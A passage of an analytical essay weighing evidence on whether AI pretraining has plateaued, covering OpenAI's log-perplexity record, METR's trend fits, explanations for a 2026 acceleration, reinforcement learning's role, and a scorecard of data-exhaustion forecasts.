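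The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score −ln(0.5), or 0.69.

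OpenAI measured this on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each one back into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
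| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The record of pretraining loss covers 13 models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

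The first line makes the early progress look steadier than it was. It falls by 0.022 a year from late 2022 to February 2026, or about 0.07 in total, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, so the loss hardly moved for most of the period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

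A few months into 2026, the loss was falling faster than at any time since GPT-4. At the end of 2025, someone who saw this record could still reasonably have concluded that Sutskever was right and pretraining had reached its limit.

### How far to trust the measure

The record covers one company and one kind of text. OpenAI could have lowered its loss on code by adding more code to its training data, without getting better at predicting prose. The company has also acknowledged that the test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

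OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. If a new method splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, each token contains more of the code and is harder to predict. A model's loss would then rise from 0.91 to 1.01 even if it predicted the code exactly as well as before. Left uncorrected, that increase would hide more progress than the whole step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It could make the flat years look worse than they were, but a change made in 2024 wouldn't explain a fall in 2026.

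The chart also uses the dates when OpenAI released or tested its models, not when it trained them. If the company held a model back for six months, the curve would look flat and then steep. A dozen or so models are also not many for estimating two slopes and the point where they meet.

On December 4, 2026, a second company published its own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. Mowshowitz warns that figures from different companies are hard to compare because their tokens and training data differ. Still, the direction of each curve is informative, and neither suggests that pretraining has stopped working.

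### A backlog or a faster pace

The steep fall in 2026 may not reflect a new rate of progress. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the fall matches what outsiders already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, OpenAI also had far more computing power than it had used for earlier models. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and made a few progressively larger training runs in quick succession.

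The timing fits this explanation. The bend in METR's lines comes at about the time of Spud, and gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months, longer than the three or four that outsiders think the largest runs take. gw claims that METR should have treated this as the default explanation, but does not claim to have proved any of it.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. Loss fell by about 0.04 a year, from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026. That is twice METR's slow rate and a quarter of its fast one. A further fall to 0.70 would take about five months at the fast rate and a year and a half at the average. Pachocki leans toward faster progress and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

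A backlog is the simpler explanation, and it requires no change in the underlying pace of research. But a company can use up a backlog only once, so the models of 2027 should show which explanation is better.

Neither account reveals how much human text OpenAI used. Loss can fall because the model is larger, the training method is better, or the data is better chosen, and OpenAI has not said how much each contributed. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power, which would at least separate larger runs from more efficient ones. But a shortage of text, if there was one, had not stopped pretraining from improving.

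Sutskever seems to have moved the date when pretraining would run out of data. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called the data "very clearly finite" but said that it would run out "at some point". He had also heard that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models.

### Training on tasks instead of text

OpenAI's models improved a lot while their pretraining loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before it answers. The two had nearly equal pretraining losses, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

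In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a software repair, and a program or another model grades the result. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to a good grade. The developer needs tasks and a way to grade them, but the model writes most of the text. If a model tries a 50-token problem 100 times at 10,000 tokens an attempt, it produces a million tokens of training material, or 20,000 for each token a person wrote.

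Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computing power because the attempts are long and the model learns relatively little from each. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever repeated reports that companies were already using more computing power for it than for pretraining. He also said they had teams whose whole job was to produce new sets of tasks.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index. On that index, o3 scored 147 in April 2025 (slightly below Lorica's figure) and the Pro version of GPT-5.2 scored 155 that December. Lower pretraining loss contributed little to this eight-point rise in eight months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers made several changes in the same few months, including letting models compute for longer before answering, so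 reinforcement learning may not account for all of the speedup.

The commentator nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both accelerations, reaching Anthropic later. Some people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with the research, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the scores alone.

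Pretraining still contributes to overall AI progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is not sure that the leading companies' models behave similarly, but if they do, a complete halt in pretraining would have cut the pace of progress by about half.

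Loss also tracks capability less closely than OpenAI's chart might suggest. Two capability indices show no counterpart to the sharp break in OpenAI's loss record, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Capabilities did not begin to rise seven times as fast in February 2026, though they were improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion about the skills used in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found those skills increasingly hard to measure.

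### The case that scaling is reaching its limits

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on November 10, 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling, the use of ever more computing power and data, with the main advances of the past five years. The panel thinks scaling is now running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

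This is close to what Sutskever predicted in 2024, and the growth of reinforcement learning supports it. The panel's claim is weaker if readers take it to mean that larger training runs no longer help. OpenAI published its record twelve days later, and if gw is right, larger runs were part of the reason the loss fell. There could still be a shortage of good new text, because developers can compensate for a while with better filtering, repetition and rewriting, and the loss would fall in the meantime.

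There are also reasons to doubt that tasks can replace text indefinitely. Sutskever suspects that companies choose tasks resembling the tests by which others will judge their models. He compares the resulting models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it without becoming a better programmer in general. Progress did not accelerate on Epoch AI's fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work.

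Cost also limits reinforcement learning. When it was a small part of training, a company could increase it tenfold or a hundredfold by moving computing power from elsewhere. Once it takes up half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. Some of the progress of 2024 to 2026 may therefore have been a one-time gain. But an OpenAI model has since produced groundbreaking mathematics, which is hard to explain as the result of practice for tests.

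### Which forecasts can be scored

| Claim | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text runs out before 2026 | 2022 | Datasets passed the estimated stock, but no halt followed |
| Pretraining "as we know it" will end | December 2024 | No date given; effort has shifted, but pretraining still improves |
| Human knowledge was used up in 2024 | January 2025 | Wrong for public text, judging by disclosed datasets |
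| Public text is fully used between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028 | June 2024 | Open |
| Public text could be fully used before 2030 | September 2025 | Open |
| Low-quality text runs out between 2030 and 2050 | 2022 | Open |

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text is the only dated forecast in the table whose date has passed. Taken literally, it did well, since Qwen3's dataset was larger than even the top of the estimated range. But it failed as a warning of a bottleneck because the estimate left out so much usable web text.

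The 2024 forecast cannot fail before the end of 2032. Its range was an 80 percent interval, which leaves about a 10 percent chance each of an earlier or later date, so the lack of a confirmed case of exhaustion by late 2026 is unsurprising. The forecast could come true before 2032, but outsiders might not find out. Only a developer can say how much human-written text it trained on, and the developers likely to exhaust the supply first have stopped publishing that figure.
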